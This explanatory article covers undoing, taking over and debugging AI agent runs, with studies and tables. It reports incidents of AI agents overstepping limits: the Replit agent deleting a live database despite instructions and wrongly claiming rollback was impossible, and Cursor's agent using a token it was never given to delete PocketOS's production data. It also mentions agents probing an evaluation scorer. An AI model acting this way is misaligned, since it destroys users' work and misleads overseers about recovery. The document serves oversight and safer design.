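Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The first always restores the copy saved before the edit. The second restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only the agent's changes. Each result below was the same for all four test files.

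| Later edit by another person | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In a separate paragraph | Later edit erased | Nothing restored, later edit kept | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| On the same line | Later edit erased | Nothing restored, later edit kept | Nothing restored, later edit kept |

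The merge gives the best result, but only because the colleague's edit is in a separate paragraph. If the colleague had changed "10–11 June" to "10–11 June, Room 4", the program couldn't determine which part to keep and would leave the decision to a person. That seems right, since stopping for a decision does less harm than silently deleting somebody's work. A merge also doesn't check whether separate edits still make sense together. If the colleague had invited a speaker who is free only on 10 June, the merge would keep the talk in an agenda that no longer has that date.

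The researchers made the edits one after another, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if a colleague is typing while the harness restores the file.

### Git, SQLite and browser drafts

Undo commands can also fail in ways that depend on the program. Waghmare and Sufi tried several undo commands in Git, which programmers use to keep versions of their code, and in SQLite, a small database program.

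A commit is a saved version in Git. After an ordinary commit, the usual undo command (a soft reset) restored everything the researchers measured. If the agent had committed in the middle of merging two branches, the command restored the files but deleted the markers that record an unfinished merge. If a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

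In SQLite, deleting a table that the agent had created usually restored the database to its original state. If the table numbered its rows automatically, an internal table for the numbering remained. If somebody had added a row to the agent's table in the meantime, the deletion destroyed that row too. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that compared only the database before the agent's change and after the undo would have missed the loss.

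SQLite's rollback command couldn't reverse the agent's updates because the tool had committed them before it returned. The harness reversed them by saving each old value and writing it back only if the row still held the agent's value, so it didn't overwrite later changes.

The browser experiments tested whether an unsaved draft survives when an agent closes a tab. Reopening the tab restored text typed in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers, while a page that saved every change on the user's computer kept its text in all three. "Close a tab" therefore has no single reversibility class. The browsers ran under different conditions, so Safari itself may not have caused the difference.

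All these experiments used a few small, artificial examples that the researchers chose because they suspected problems. The results prove that the exceptions exist, but not that they are common.

### The Replit database

A user also needs to know whether recovery is possible, and the agent's answer may be unreliable. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that the agent had deleted his live database of records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all earlier versions. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

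The published accounts don't establish why the agent gave the wrong answer. A model can make a confident statement about backups without checking them, so the agent was not necessarily concealing anything. A user can't tell from the statement alone whether the model checked. A user who believed the wrong answer might have spent days re-entering data, and every new entry would have made a later restoration harder to reconcile.

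The harness or the service should therefore list the saved versions itself, including when it made each one and what it covers. An agent's claim that it has restored everything also needs checking, because it may have restored the files and overlooked the hotel booking. Until the user knows what she can recover, the safest course is to stop further changes and copy the damaged state, so that a failed recovery doesn't make matters worse.

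### Testing an undo

Developers can test an undo before anyone needs it. The experiments by Waghmare and Sufi suggest checking separately that the mistake is gone and that later work has survived. Zhuang and colleagues' results add a reason to check that the agent can continue properly afterwards. A test could run as follows:

1. Choose what to compare, such as file contents, access rights, database rows, calendar entries and bookings. Record their state from the services themselves, not from the agent's report.
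2. Let the agent make a known mistake in a test account.
3. In some runs, have a second person edit the same material afterwards. Include an edit elsewhere in the file, an edit to the same line, and an edit that relies on the agent's mistake.
4. Run the undo, and in some runs interrupt it halfway and start it again.
5. Compare the result with the original state plus the second person's legitimate edits. Comparing it with the original state alone would reward an undo that erased those edits.
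6. List every effect that remains, with its cost and the people it concerns.
7. Let the agent continue, and look for duplicate bookings, payments and messages.

For the workshop, a developer could write down in advance what a complete undo of steps 2 to 6 should leave.

| Item | Expected state after the undo | Effects that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared agenda | May dates, with colleagues' later edits | People who read 10–11 June |
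| Calendar entry | May dates | Any notifications already sent |
| May hotel | A new booking, if rooms are left | The $200 fee and any rise in price |
| June hotel | No booking | The $150 fee |
| Guests' inboxes | The original email and a correction | Tickets that guests have bought |
| Agent's context and memory | No claim that the workshop is on 10–11 June | A note that the guests received those dates |

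The user wouldn't want all of this, since she is moving the workshop out of May and has no use for the old hotel. But she can see from the test what each reversal involves and choose the ones she needs. The harness should show her the same list of remaining effects after a real undo, because if she sees only "rollback complete", she won't know that she still needs to contact 40 people.

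## Taking over the task and handing it back

After the agent has stopped and the user has undone any unwanted changes, the workshop still has to be moved. She can give the agent a new instruction, edit its work directly, finish the job by hand, or work on it and then return it to the agent. Stopping the agent doesn't by itself put her back in charge. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses the category "intervention or handoff failure" for cases in which a user has recognised a problem but her attempt to stop the agent or take over doesn't restore human control.

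Suppose she pauses the agent after step 3. The agenda and the calendar show 10–11 June, but the hotel is still booked for May and no guest has seen the new dates.

| Choice | What she does | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Give a new instruction | Types "the dates are 17–18 June" | What is wrong and, afterwards, whether the agent corrected it everywhere |
| Edit the work directly | Changes the agenda and the calendar entry | Every place where the agent wrote the wrong date |
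| Finish by hand | Also changes the hotels and emails the guests | What is done, what is open, the terms of each booking and the guest list |
| Return the task to the agent | Presses "resume" after her edits | Which of her changes the agent has seen |

People prefer to give instructions, probably because that requires the least knowledge. *Atria Dawn* (2026) covers 588 difficulties, each the most consequential one that a participant recalled from a task with agents. People helped to resolve 76% of them. They added context or clarified requirements in 35.2% of cases, and diagnosed the problem or changed the method in 34.7%. They edited part of the work themselves in 3.2% and took over in 0.7%, or about four tasks. People may forget small edits, so the share of direct editing could be higher, but the gap between instructing and editing is too wide for forgetting alone to explain.

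### What the user's role allows

Some products don't offer all four choices. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines five levels by the role the user plays.

| User's role | New instructions | Direct edits and takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | She directs the work, and the agent helps on request | She already has control |
| Collaborator | At any time | At any time |
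| Consultant | By message; she can pause the agent and have it redo steps | Possibly neither |
| Approver | Only when the agent is blocked or needs a decision | Not part of the role |
| Observer | None | None, apart from an emergency off-switch |

The essay treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's ability. A developer could build the same workshop agent for a collaborator or an observer. As an observer, the user could stop it after step 4, but would then have to find a hotel herself.

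These roles describe the controls in the agent's own interface. The user of a consultant-level agent can still open the shared agenda in another window and change the date. Because she hasn't formally taken over, nothing may prompt the harness to tell the agent about the change.

As with a stop, how well a takeover works also depends on how the system handles actions in progress or just finished (*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, 2025).

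### The handback problem

Robot engineers faced the problem of handing a task back long before language models existed. *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, 1997) describes work at NASA's Johnson Space Center on robots that do most of a job alone. Under traded control, a person takes complete control for a difficult part of the job or to get the robot out of danger, then returns control to the robot.

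The robot doesn't know what the person changed or which parts of the job she completed. She may have forgotten to secure a fastener that the robot expects to be secure. More often, she will have changed something small by accident, such as the angle of a tool. The robot then acts on an outdated model of the world, which can be dangerous.

In one example, a simulated robot on a space station has to load a light. The operator takes over the gripper and should make the left arm grasp the light, but she commands the right arm by mistake, and it picks up a fire extinguisher. The robot is monitoring for a grasp by the left arm, so it waits. She notices, commands the left arm, and gives back control. The robot stows the light, but its right arm is still holding the extinguisher. The robot has a record of this only because the programmers anticipated such slips and made it scan its other arms after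 any grasp that a human commands.

Kortenkamp and colleagues proposed several remedies:

- The robot keeps monitoring while the person works, using the same checks it would apply to its own actions.
- When it resumes, it rechecks only the things her actions are likely to have affected, since scanning everything takes too long.
- She can tell it about changes it can't sense.
- She can see what it currently believes, along with a log of what it observed while she was in control.

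The project had just begun, and the paper reports no measurements, but its diagnosis applies directly to software agents. A software agent can read a calendar entry exactly, which is easier than judging the angle of a tool through a camera. But old readings stay in its conversation, and nothing marks them as out of date.

In the workshop example, the user changes the agenda to 17–18 June by hand and presses "resume". The agent's conversation still contains the agenda as it was after step 2, so the agent books a hotel for 10–11 June. It then adds the hotel's address to the agenda. If its editing tool replaces the whole document, the agent writes back the old text with the address added, which erases the user's correction. Even an agent that rereads the agenda could mistake 17–18 June for an error and change it back to match the dates in its conversation.

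### A procedure for handing back

Some systems already include parts of a remedy. According to *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), the browser agent CowPilot receives a history of the user's actions when it resumes. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of agents in professional software, an expert can take control, correct the work and hand it back, and the agent continues from the updated environment. A fuller procedure would be:

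1. Lock the shared objects. While the user has control, the harness refuses any change by the agent or its background jobs to the agenda, the calendar entry and the hotel bookings. It also waits for actions already under way, or tells her that their outcome is unknown.
2. Record her edits. The harness saves each object when she takes over and again when she finishes, and lists the differences. It also asks about anything she did elsewhere, since a phone call to the hotel leaves no trace in the calendar.
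3. Make the agent reread the state. The harness fetches the current agenda, calendar entry and bookings, puts them in the conversation, and labels the earlier copies as out of date. The model may not think to do this itself.
4. Show a revised plan. The plan lists the remaining steps with their values, and treats the user's edits as fixed.
5. Resume. The harness releases the locks. Before each later write, it checks that the object is still in the version the agent last read, and refuses the write if it isn't.

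Step 4 is necessary because an edit doesn't show how far the user meant it to apply. If she changes the date in the agenda, she almost certainly wants the agent to update the hotel and the email to match, but if she rewords the welcome paragraph, she probably doesn't want it to reword the email too. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* studies when users expect an agent to adopt their edits, carry on independently, or leave a part of the task to them. A harness can't reliably infer the intended scope from the edit alone, but the user can settle it in a few seconds by looking at the plan.

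The version check in step 5 also covers edits the user makes without taking over, and edits by her colleagues, whom the harness usually can't lock out. But it protects only the object itself, so if the agent never writes to the agenda again, the check won't stop it from booking the wrong hotel.

Handing a task back to the agent takes time, and near the end of a job it may not be worth it. If the user needs one minute to hand the task back and two to review the result, she saves time by handing back three steps that would take her ten minutes. If only the email is left, she might as well send it herself.

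### Changing the instruction during a run

If the user gives an instruction instead of editing, the agent has to work out which of its earlier steps are now wrong. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using three kinds of interruption. An addition supplies a missing detail, a revision corrects a wrong one, and a retraction removes a requirement. The message about 17–18 June is an addition if the user never gave dates, and a revision if she gave the wrong ones.

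They used WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of a web forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, a shop's management system and a map. For each task, they ran the agent on the incomplete or mistaken request and counted its actions. They then replayed the run to 60% of its length, inserted the user's message, and let the agent continue. The paper's counts of completed tasks give these success rates after one interruption:

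| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

Without the message, the agents met the user's final request in only 1–5% of revision tasks, 8–13% of addition tasks and 13–30% of retraction tasks, so they clearly use corrections when they get them. With the message, most successes came within about ten actions of it, so a user whose agent has not succeeded by then should probably step in again.

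The rates don't measure how much harm an interruption does, because Zou and colleagues didn't test the agents with the complete request from the start. In their comparison runs, the agents never received the correction. The agents would have failed some of these tasks anyway. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The handback problem can arise without any edit by the user. In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported the times for the old route. In a successful run, the agent changed the field and had the map recompute the route before answering.

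Zou and colleagues conclude that larger models cope better with late interruptions and smaller models with early ones. Opus improved from 47% when the message came a fifth of the way through to 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. The evidence for smaller models is weaker, because Haiku and DeepSeek have identical results in the table on every website at three of the four positions, which looks like a copying error.

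The benchmark also doesn't test whether an agent notices that somebody has changed the page, because its simulated user sends messages but never touches the websites.

### Interrupting the model's reasoning

A correction can also arrive while the model is still reasoning, before it has chosen an action. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, cut into the reasoning of open-weight models on maths and programming problems. They either demanded an answer at once, asked the model to hurry, or changed the problem. Each intervention had its own typical failure:

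- Reasoning leakage followed the demand for an immediate answer. The models carried on reasoning inside the answer, which was sometimes ten times its normal length. In programming tasks, they reasoned in the code comments.
- Panic followed the request to hurry. Some models broke off almost at once and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%.
- Self-doubt followed a change to the problem. The models questioned whether the update was right and went on with the original version. When the update came late, performance fell by up to 60%.

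Self-doubt matters most for the workshop. In one example, a user corrected a range of scores from 0–*y* to 1–*y*, and the model kept returning to the original wording, even though it had been instructed to expect updates. Wu and colleagues added a short text after each update, written as if by the model, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This eliminated self-doubt on the two easier sets of maths problems and reduced it on the harder ones. A harness could add such a text too, but only to messages it knows are from the user. If it marked text from a web page as the user's, it would help an attacker redirect the agent.

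These were single problems with no tools, so the effect sizes may not carry over to agents. A harness can also avoid the situation by discarding the unfinished reasoning and calling the model again with the correction included. This wastes a lot of computation on a long maths problem, but little for an agent that reasons briefly before each action.

### Predicting when the user will step in

If the harness could predict when a user was about to intervene, it could pause for her then and leave her alone otherwise. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University. They recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with CowPilot, which proposes one action at a time and lets the user pause it or take over. People stepped in to correct errors, to state preferences they had left out, and to get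 past pages the agent couldn't handle. Some stepped in only when they saw the agent's choices. For example, a user might ask for toothpaste and realise that she cared about the brand when the agent picked the wrong one.

Guo and colleagues grouped the participants by how often and how late they intervened, how many actions they took, and their handback rate. The handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent took at least one more action.

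| Pattern | When users step in | Whether they return control |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely, if at all | Little or nothing to return |
| Takeover | Seldom, and late | Usually not |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | Some of the time |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | Consistently |

The researchers chose to have the grouping method find four groups. A low handback rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a user distrusts the agent. If she performs the last action of the task, the measure counts that as a failure to hand back, even though nothing is left for the agent to do.

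The researchers then trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. The paper reports a 61.4–63.4% improvement in accuracy, measured in percentage points over the same models before training. The better of the two models went from 23.9% to 85.3%. But the untrained version predicted an intervention at almost every step, and a program that never predicted one would also have scored 85.3%. The trained model caught eight of the 37 interventions in the 251 test steps and raised eight false alarms.

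Users nevertheless liked the result. Sixteen people tried an agent that asked for help only when the model predicted an intervention, and their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than earlier ratings of CowPilot. Guo and colleagues go too far in attributing the whole gain to the predictions. The new agent also interrupted people less, and they might have been just as pleased with one that paused at random or at fixed points. Twelve of the 16 had never used CowPilot, so the two sets of ratings came mostly from different people.

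The model also has a limit that better training wouldn't remove, because it learns when people step in, and that depends on what they notice. A user who would overlook the 10–11 June mistake won't intervene, so even a perfect model would predict that the agent can carry on.

### Watching the agent or returning to it later

A user who watches the whole run can take over with the work fresh in her mind, but she gives up much of the time she meant to save. In Guo and colleagues' ten tasks, the agent's actions took 93 seconds on average and the user's took 24. Participants gave a neutral 4.05 out of 7 when asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone. *Task-State Governance* notes that people supervise less well when they only monitor, so watching also prepares them less than it seems to.

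A user who does something else while the agent works has to reconstruct the state of the work if the run goes wrong. Under the earlier assumptions of ten seconds per call, a 5% chance of a wrong booking, and time worth $36 an hour, watching all seven calls of the workshop run costs 70 cents. Reconstruction costs $3 if it takes five minutes, but only 5% of runs need it, so its expected cost is 15 cents. Watching a run of 300 calls costs $30. Counting only the user's time, it is cheaper to do something else.

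Taking time to catch up is riskier when the situation is getting worse. If the agent stops after step 4, rooms may sell out during the five minutes she spends reading. The pilots who took over an iced-up aircraft had the same problem. Constant watching guards against this but takes much more attention than approval prompts and stops at a safe point.

A display of finished and open work can also shorten the five minutes, especially if it shows which commitments have deadlines and which values the remaining steps will use.

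## Finding out why the error happened

Correcting the workshop's dates doesn't fix whatever led the agent to choose 10–11 June, so the next job may go wrong in the same way. An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the faulty line, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently because of an early decision whose effects appear only many steps later. The first sign of the workshop agent's mistake at step 2 might be a puzzled reply from a guest after step 6.

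A user or developer can look for the cause as follows:

1. Preserve the evidence. Save the trace and copy the affected documents, calendar entries and booking records. Undoing the agent's work destroys some of this evidence, so the copying has to come right after the stop.
2. Find the first wrong step. The hotel booking has the wrong dates, but the agent had already written them into the agenda.
3. List rival causes. The agent may have misread an ambiguous note in the calendar, picked up an old proposal stored with the guest list, or received the wrong entry from the calendar tool.
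4. Return to the point just before the wrong step and rerun it with one thing changed. Do this several times, because a model can give different outputs for the same input.
5. Fix the cause that made a difference, and test the fix on the original job.

### What the trace has to hold

A model's output depends on its entire input, so a transcript of the chat isn't enough for this procedure. The harness has to record the following information during the run, since it can't reconstruct most of this information afterwards.

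| Record | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| The full input to each model call, including standing instructions, tool descriptions and any summary that replaced older messages | Check whether an instruction still reached the model |
| The exact model version and its settings | Rerun the same model |
| The full output, including any written reasoning the supplier releases | See what the model requested and what grounds it gave |
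| Each action's exact values, its times and its unedited result | Tell a bad request from a faulty tool |
| The permissions in force, the approval prompts and the user's answers | Check whether she saw the wrong date and allowed it |
| The credential behind each action, and everything it could reach | Find out why the action was possible |
| The version of each outside object before and after the action | Rebuild the starting state for a rerun |
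| The agent or sub-agent that made each call | Follow a value that passed from one agent to another |

The first record would show whether Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent had lost her instruction to confirm before acting. Access to complete traces can also make automated diagnosis substantially more accurate, according to TraceElephant benchmark results reported in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

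The harness should keep the trace where the agent can't edit it. It should record each credential's name and what it gives access to, but never its secret value, or the trace becomes one more place where an agent can find a working credential.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses and kept its database with the hosting company Railway. The coding agent Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy for testing. It found a Railway access token on the user's computer and sent a single request, which took nine seconds and deleted the volume (the storage that held the live database) and apparently its backups too. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent wrote a confession afterwards.

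An agent's explanation of why it deleted something may be wrong, just as the Replit agent's claim that a rollback was impossible was false. The model writes the explanation in a separate call after the event, when its input already contains the deletion, the result and any complaint from the user. An apology with a plausible explanation is a likely continuation of that text, even if the explanation is incorrect. The model has no stored memory of choosing to delete anything. It does process the earlier text again, which recreates much of what it computed the first time, and its explanation could draw on that, but nothing ensures that it does. Even reasoning that a model writes before it acts can omit what influenced it.

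A confession can still suggest hypotheses. If an agent writes that it assumed a token covered only the staging environment, an investigator can look for anything in the trace that suggested this, remove it and rerun the step. A developer could also test confessions by inserting a deletion the model never requested into a conversation and asking the model why it deleted the data. If the model confesses just as readily, its confessions are weak evidence about causes.

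Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. Records of actions and messages can support a judgement about what the agents were pursuing, but they can't establish what inside the models made them pursue it.

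Other causes of the PocketOS loss are much easier to check. Railway and Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had reason to blame each other, but they agree about the token. Crane said PocketOS had created it for routine work on internet domains and would never have stored it had anyone known it could delete live data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens with narrower access, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

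The second cause was that Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume in its dashboard, but carried out a program's deletion request immediately and without confirmation. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the company had documented this.

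Crane and Abdelwahab give different accounts of the backups. Crane said that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old. Abdelwahab writes that the request also triggered a deletion of the backups, which made them look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. In both accounts, PocketOS couldn't restore a recent copy by itself.

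| Condition | How to check it | Effect of the same request without it |
|---|---|---|
| The token covered the whole account | Inspect its permissions | With a token for staging only, Railway would have refused |
| The deletion took effect at once | Delete an empty test volume | PocketOS would have had 48 hours to cancel |
| Deleting the volume also removed access to its backups | Delete a test volume that has backups | PocketOS could have restored a recent backup |

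An investigator can establish all this without knowing anything about the model. But these conditions explain only why one request could do so much damage, not why the agent sent it. Abdelwahab writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. This fits the events, but without reruns it is no better supported than a confession. To test it, an investigator could return the agent to the point before it looked for a token and connect it to a fake hosting service that records deletion requests without carrying them out. Reruns with the volume clearly labelled "production" would show whether the agent had confused the two environments.

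On 27 April, three days after the deletion, Crane posted that Railway had recovered his data (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Abdelwahab confirms this but doesn't specify which copy Railway used. By 1 May, when Railway published *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), it was also delaying deletions requested by a program for 48 hours. It now delays the deletion of backups too. Railway could do all of this without knowing why the agent had requested the deletion.

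### Locating the first wrong step

A long trace can contain several mistakes, and many of them may be harmless or merely follow from an earlier one. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the one to look for by imagining a correction. Take a failed run, replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, and let the later steps adjust. If the run now succeeds, the error at *t* is decisive. If several errors are decisive, the earliest counts as the cause:

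*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which the original run fails and the run corrected at *t* succeeds

In the workshop example, correcting the date at step 2 makes every later step correct, whereas correcting only the hotel booking at step 5 would leave the wrong date in the agenda. Step 2 is therefore the decisive error, unless the agent should already have asked the user for dates at step 1. We can't use the definition to decide that, because applying it requires already knowing which actions were mistakes. At PocketOS, the first mistake could be the deletion, the use of a token that nobody had given the agent for this task, or the search that found the token.

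Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts read 184 failure logs and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. They judged what a correction would have achieved without rerunning the systems. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, and each expert was unsure about 15–30% of the labels. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) likewise describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous.

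The researchers then asked language models to find the step. GPT-4o either read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it reported an error, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the error. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step worked best for naming the step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, barely better than the roughly 11.6% expected from picking a step at random. On the longest logs, of 93–130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero.

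Results have improved since. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that searches backwards through the dependencies between steps. Zheng and colleagues asked newer models the question directly. The short logs below have at most ten steps, and the long ones come from a more complex system.

| Method | Exact step, short logs | Exact step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 20.4% | 7.9% |
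| Dependency search (*FALAT*) | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Best newer model in each column (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

The results in the last row are uncertain. The percentages imply test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs, so the true rate for long logs could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 58%. The dataset has been public since 2025, so the newer models may also have been trained on it. Even if the reported figures are accurate, the best model names the wrong step in most long logs.

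Zheng and colleagues also found that smaller models' activations contain more information about an error than their answers do. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of open-weight models to pick out the faulty step. For one model with seven billion parameters, the classifier was right on 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right on at most 14.3%. The comparison is uneven, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples and the model was not. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that activations separate root-cause steps from other steps only to a limited extent unless further training transforms them. Still, the gap between the classifier's accuracy and the model's is another reason to distrust a model's account of an error.

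Errors that researchers plant are much easier to find than errors that arise naturally. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program that scores each step by its words and fragments of words. It identified an accepted step in 90.9% of 6,257 runs, most of which contained one planted error. On 218 natural failures, its success rate was 27.1%, compared with 18.8% for the method from *ASCon* (2026) and 11.0% for the method from *StepFinder* (2026) in the same test.

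The program may have recognized the planted errors by their wording. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words, a version of the program still found 86.8% of the errors, so it can hardly have been checking whether each step was correct. On planted errors from agent frameworks absent from its training, the program named the right step in 49.0% of runs, while always naming the last step would have been right in 49.4%.

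These tools are more useful for making a shortlist. On another set of 126 natural failures, with about nine steps each, the program's top three choices included the faulty step 77.8% of the time. Always choosing the first three steps would have included it 51.6% of the time. A person could read the three suggested steps in a few minutes, but should read the rest of the trace if none of them explains the error.

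### Asking a program why

For ordinary programs, Ko and Myers of Carnegie Mellon University built a debugger called the Whyline. A programmer points at something in the program's output and asks why it happened, or why something she expected didn't. The debugger finds the answer using a recording of the run and an analysis of the code. It works backwards from the output to the instruction that produced it, then to the earlier values and branches that the instruction depended on.

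A similar tool could partly answer the question "Why is the hotel booked for 10–11 June?" It could trace the booking to the action that made it, and that action to the model call that requested it. It couldn't trace the cause exactly beyond that call, because any part of the model's input could have influenced the output. The tool could list every place where the input mentions 10 June, but it couldn't show which of them the model had used.

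The question "Why didn't the agent ask me for the dates?" is harder still to answer. In an ordinary program, the Whyline can look for the code that would have asked and work out why the program never reached it. The workshop agent has no such code, so an investigator can only change the input and see whether the agent then asks.

### Editing a message and running again

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for this kind of experiment. It saves the state of every agent before each message. A developer can go back to any message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. The old run stays on screen beside the new one, so she can see where they diverge.

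The group tested AGDebugger on a team of five agents that had failed two research questions. One was how many at-bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season. The agents had exchanged 71 messages on this question and 90 on the other. On the baseball question, one agent had misread a table of statistics, and another had given it overly vague instructions.

Six people first used the tool to diagnose the errors. They spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before they edited anything. Their descriptions of the errors were no better than those they wrote with a version that couldn't edit or rerun, although five of the six preferred the full tool.

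Eight others then received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to get a right answer. Only two succeeded. All eight edited at least one message, and they made 24 edits in total. Fourteen of the edits made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the agent to sort the table by walks and read the first row. The rest simplified an instruction or changed the plan. Participants rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5, even though most of them didn't reach the answer.

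Both successful participants edited an early message. Epperson and colleagues suggest that late edits have less effect because the model also receives all the earlier messages, which still reflect the old approach. The same could happen in the workshop if somebody corrected the date in the hotel request but left 10–11 June in the agenda text above it.

The study was small, and it tested whether people could steer agents to an answer, which isn't quite the same as finding the cause of an error. A hint can produce the right answer even if its absence didn't cause the error. If a developer tells the workshop agent "use 17–18 June", it will probably do so regardless of what misled it before. The developer would learn more from an edit that tests one of the possible causes, such as clarifying the calendar note without adding any new instruction.

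AGDebugger restores external state only approximately. For a web browser, it reloads the page at the same address and scroll position but doesn't restore everything the page was doing. Participants were also often unsure whether an edit had worked, because the agents might have behaved differently even without it. Epperson and colleagues recommend running the same edit several times.

### How many reruns to make

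Suppose the calendar entry for the workshop contains the note "Fallback: week after 10 June". The user meant the following week, 17–18 June, but the note could also mean the days starting on 10 June. The investigator restores the conversation to the end of step 1 and calls the model again. She reads the date in the action the model requests, but doesn't let the harness carry it out. She does this 20 times with the original note and 20 times with "Fallback: 17–18 June", keeping everything else the same.

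| Calendar note | Wrong date | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fallback: week after 10 June" | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| "Fallback: 17–18 June" | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5–36% |

If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about three times in a million. The ambiguous note therefore raises the error rate for this model in this conversation. The best estimate is an increase of 75 percentage points, but with so few runs the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 87 points.

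One rerun of each version could easily have misled her. With the original note, the agent gets the date right 10% of the time, so an edit that does nothing will appear to work in one rerun out of ten. If she tries five useless edits and runs each once, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An edit that helps can also appear to fail, since the clarified note still led to the wrong date in three runs.

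The reruns can't prove that the note caused the original error, because that run happened only once and might have gone wrong anyway. Under two assumptions, she can estimate how likely the note is to be the cause. The original run must have been like the reruns, and clarifying the note must never turn a right date into a wrong one. The chance that a clear note would have prevented the original error is then

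(0.90 − 0.15) / 0.90 ≈ 0.83

That is good enough to act on, but there is still about a one in six chance that the agent would have chosen the wrong date even with a clear note.

The three remaining errors also need an explanation. An old proposal of 10 June stored with the guest list could be a second cause. To test this, she would remove the proposal and keep the clear note. Twenty runs may not be enough this time, because even if removing the proposal prevented every error, she would expect only three fewer, a drop that could easily happen by chance.

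The experiment also doesn't show how the model interprets the note. The new wording removes the ambiguity, but it also removes the string "10 June" and supplies the right dates. The model might have been copying the first June date it found, without interpreting "week after". A third version, "Fallback: the week following the week of 10 June", would help separate these explanations because it has only one reasonable reading but still contains the misleading date. If the agent still chose 10–11 June in most runs, copying would be the better explanation.

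Each rerun in these tests needs only one model call because the wrong date appears in the first action after the checkpoint. Forty reruns take less than seven minutes at ten seconds per call and change nothing outside the model. Forty complete runs of the job would take 280 calls and, with the real mail tool connected, send 1,600 emails. For an error that appears only after several actions, the investigator needs a test account or recorded tool results. Recorded results work only until the agent requests something it didn't request in the original run.

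### Choosing the fix

Rewriting the note fixes only one calendar entry. The next workshop's note may be just as ambiguous, so the developer should look for a fix that covers the whole class of error. She could have the harness ask the user to confirm any date the user didn't state. This would also catch the three errors that remained after the clarification, if the user reads the question. Neither fix requires the developer to know exactly how the model arrived at 10–11 June.

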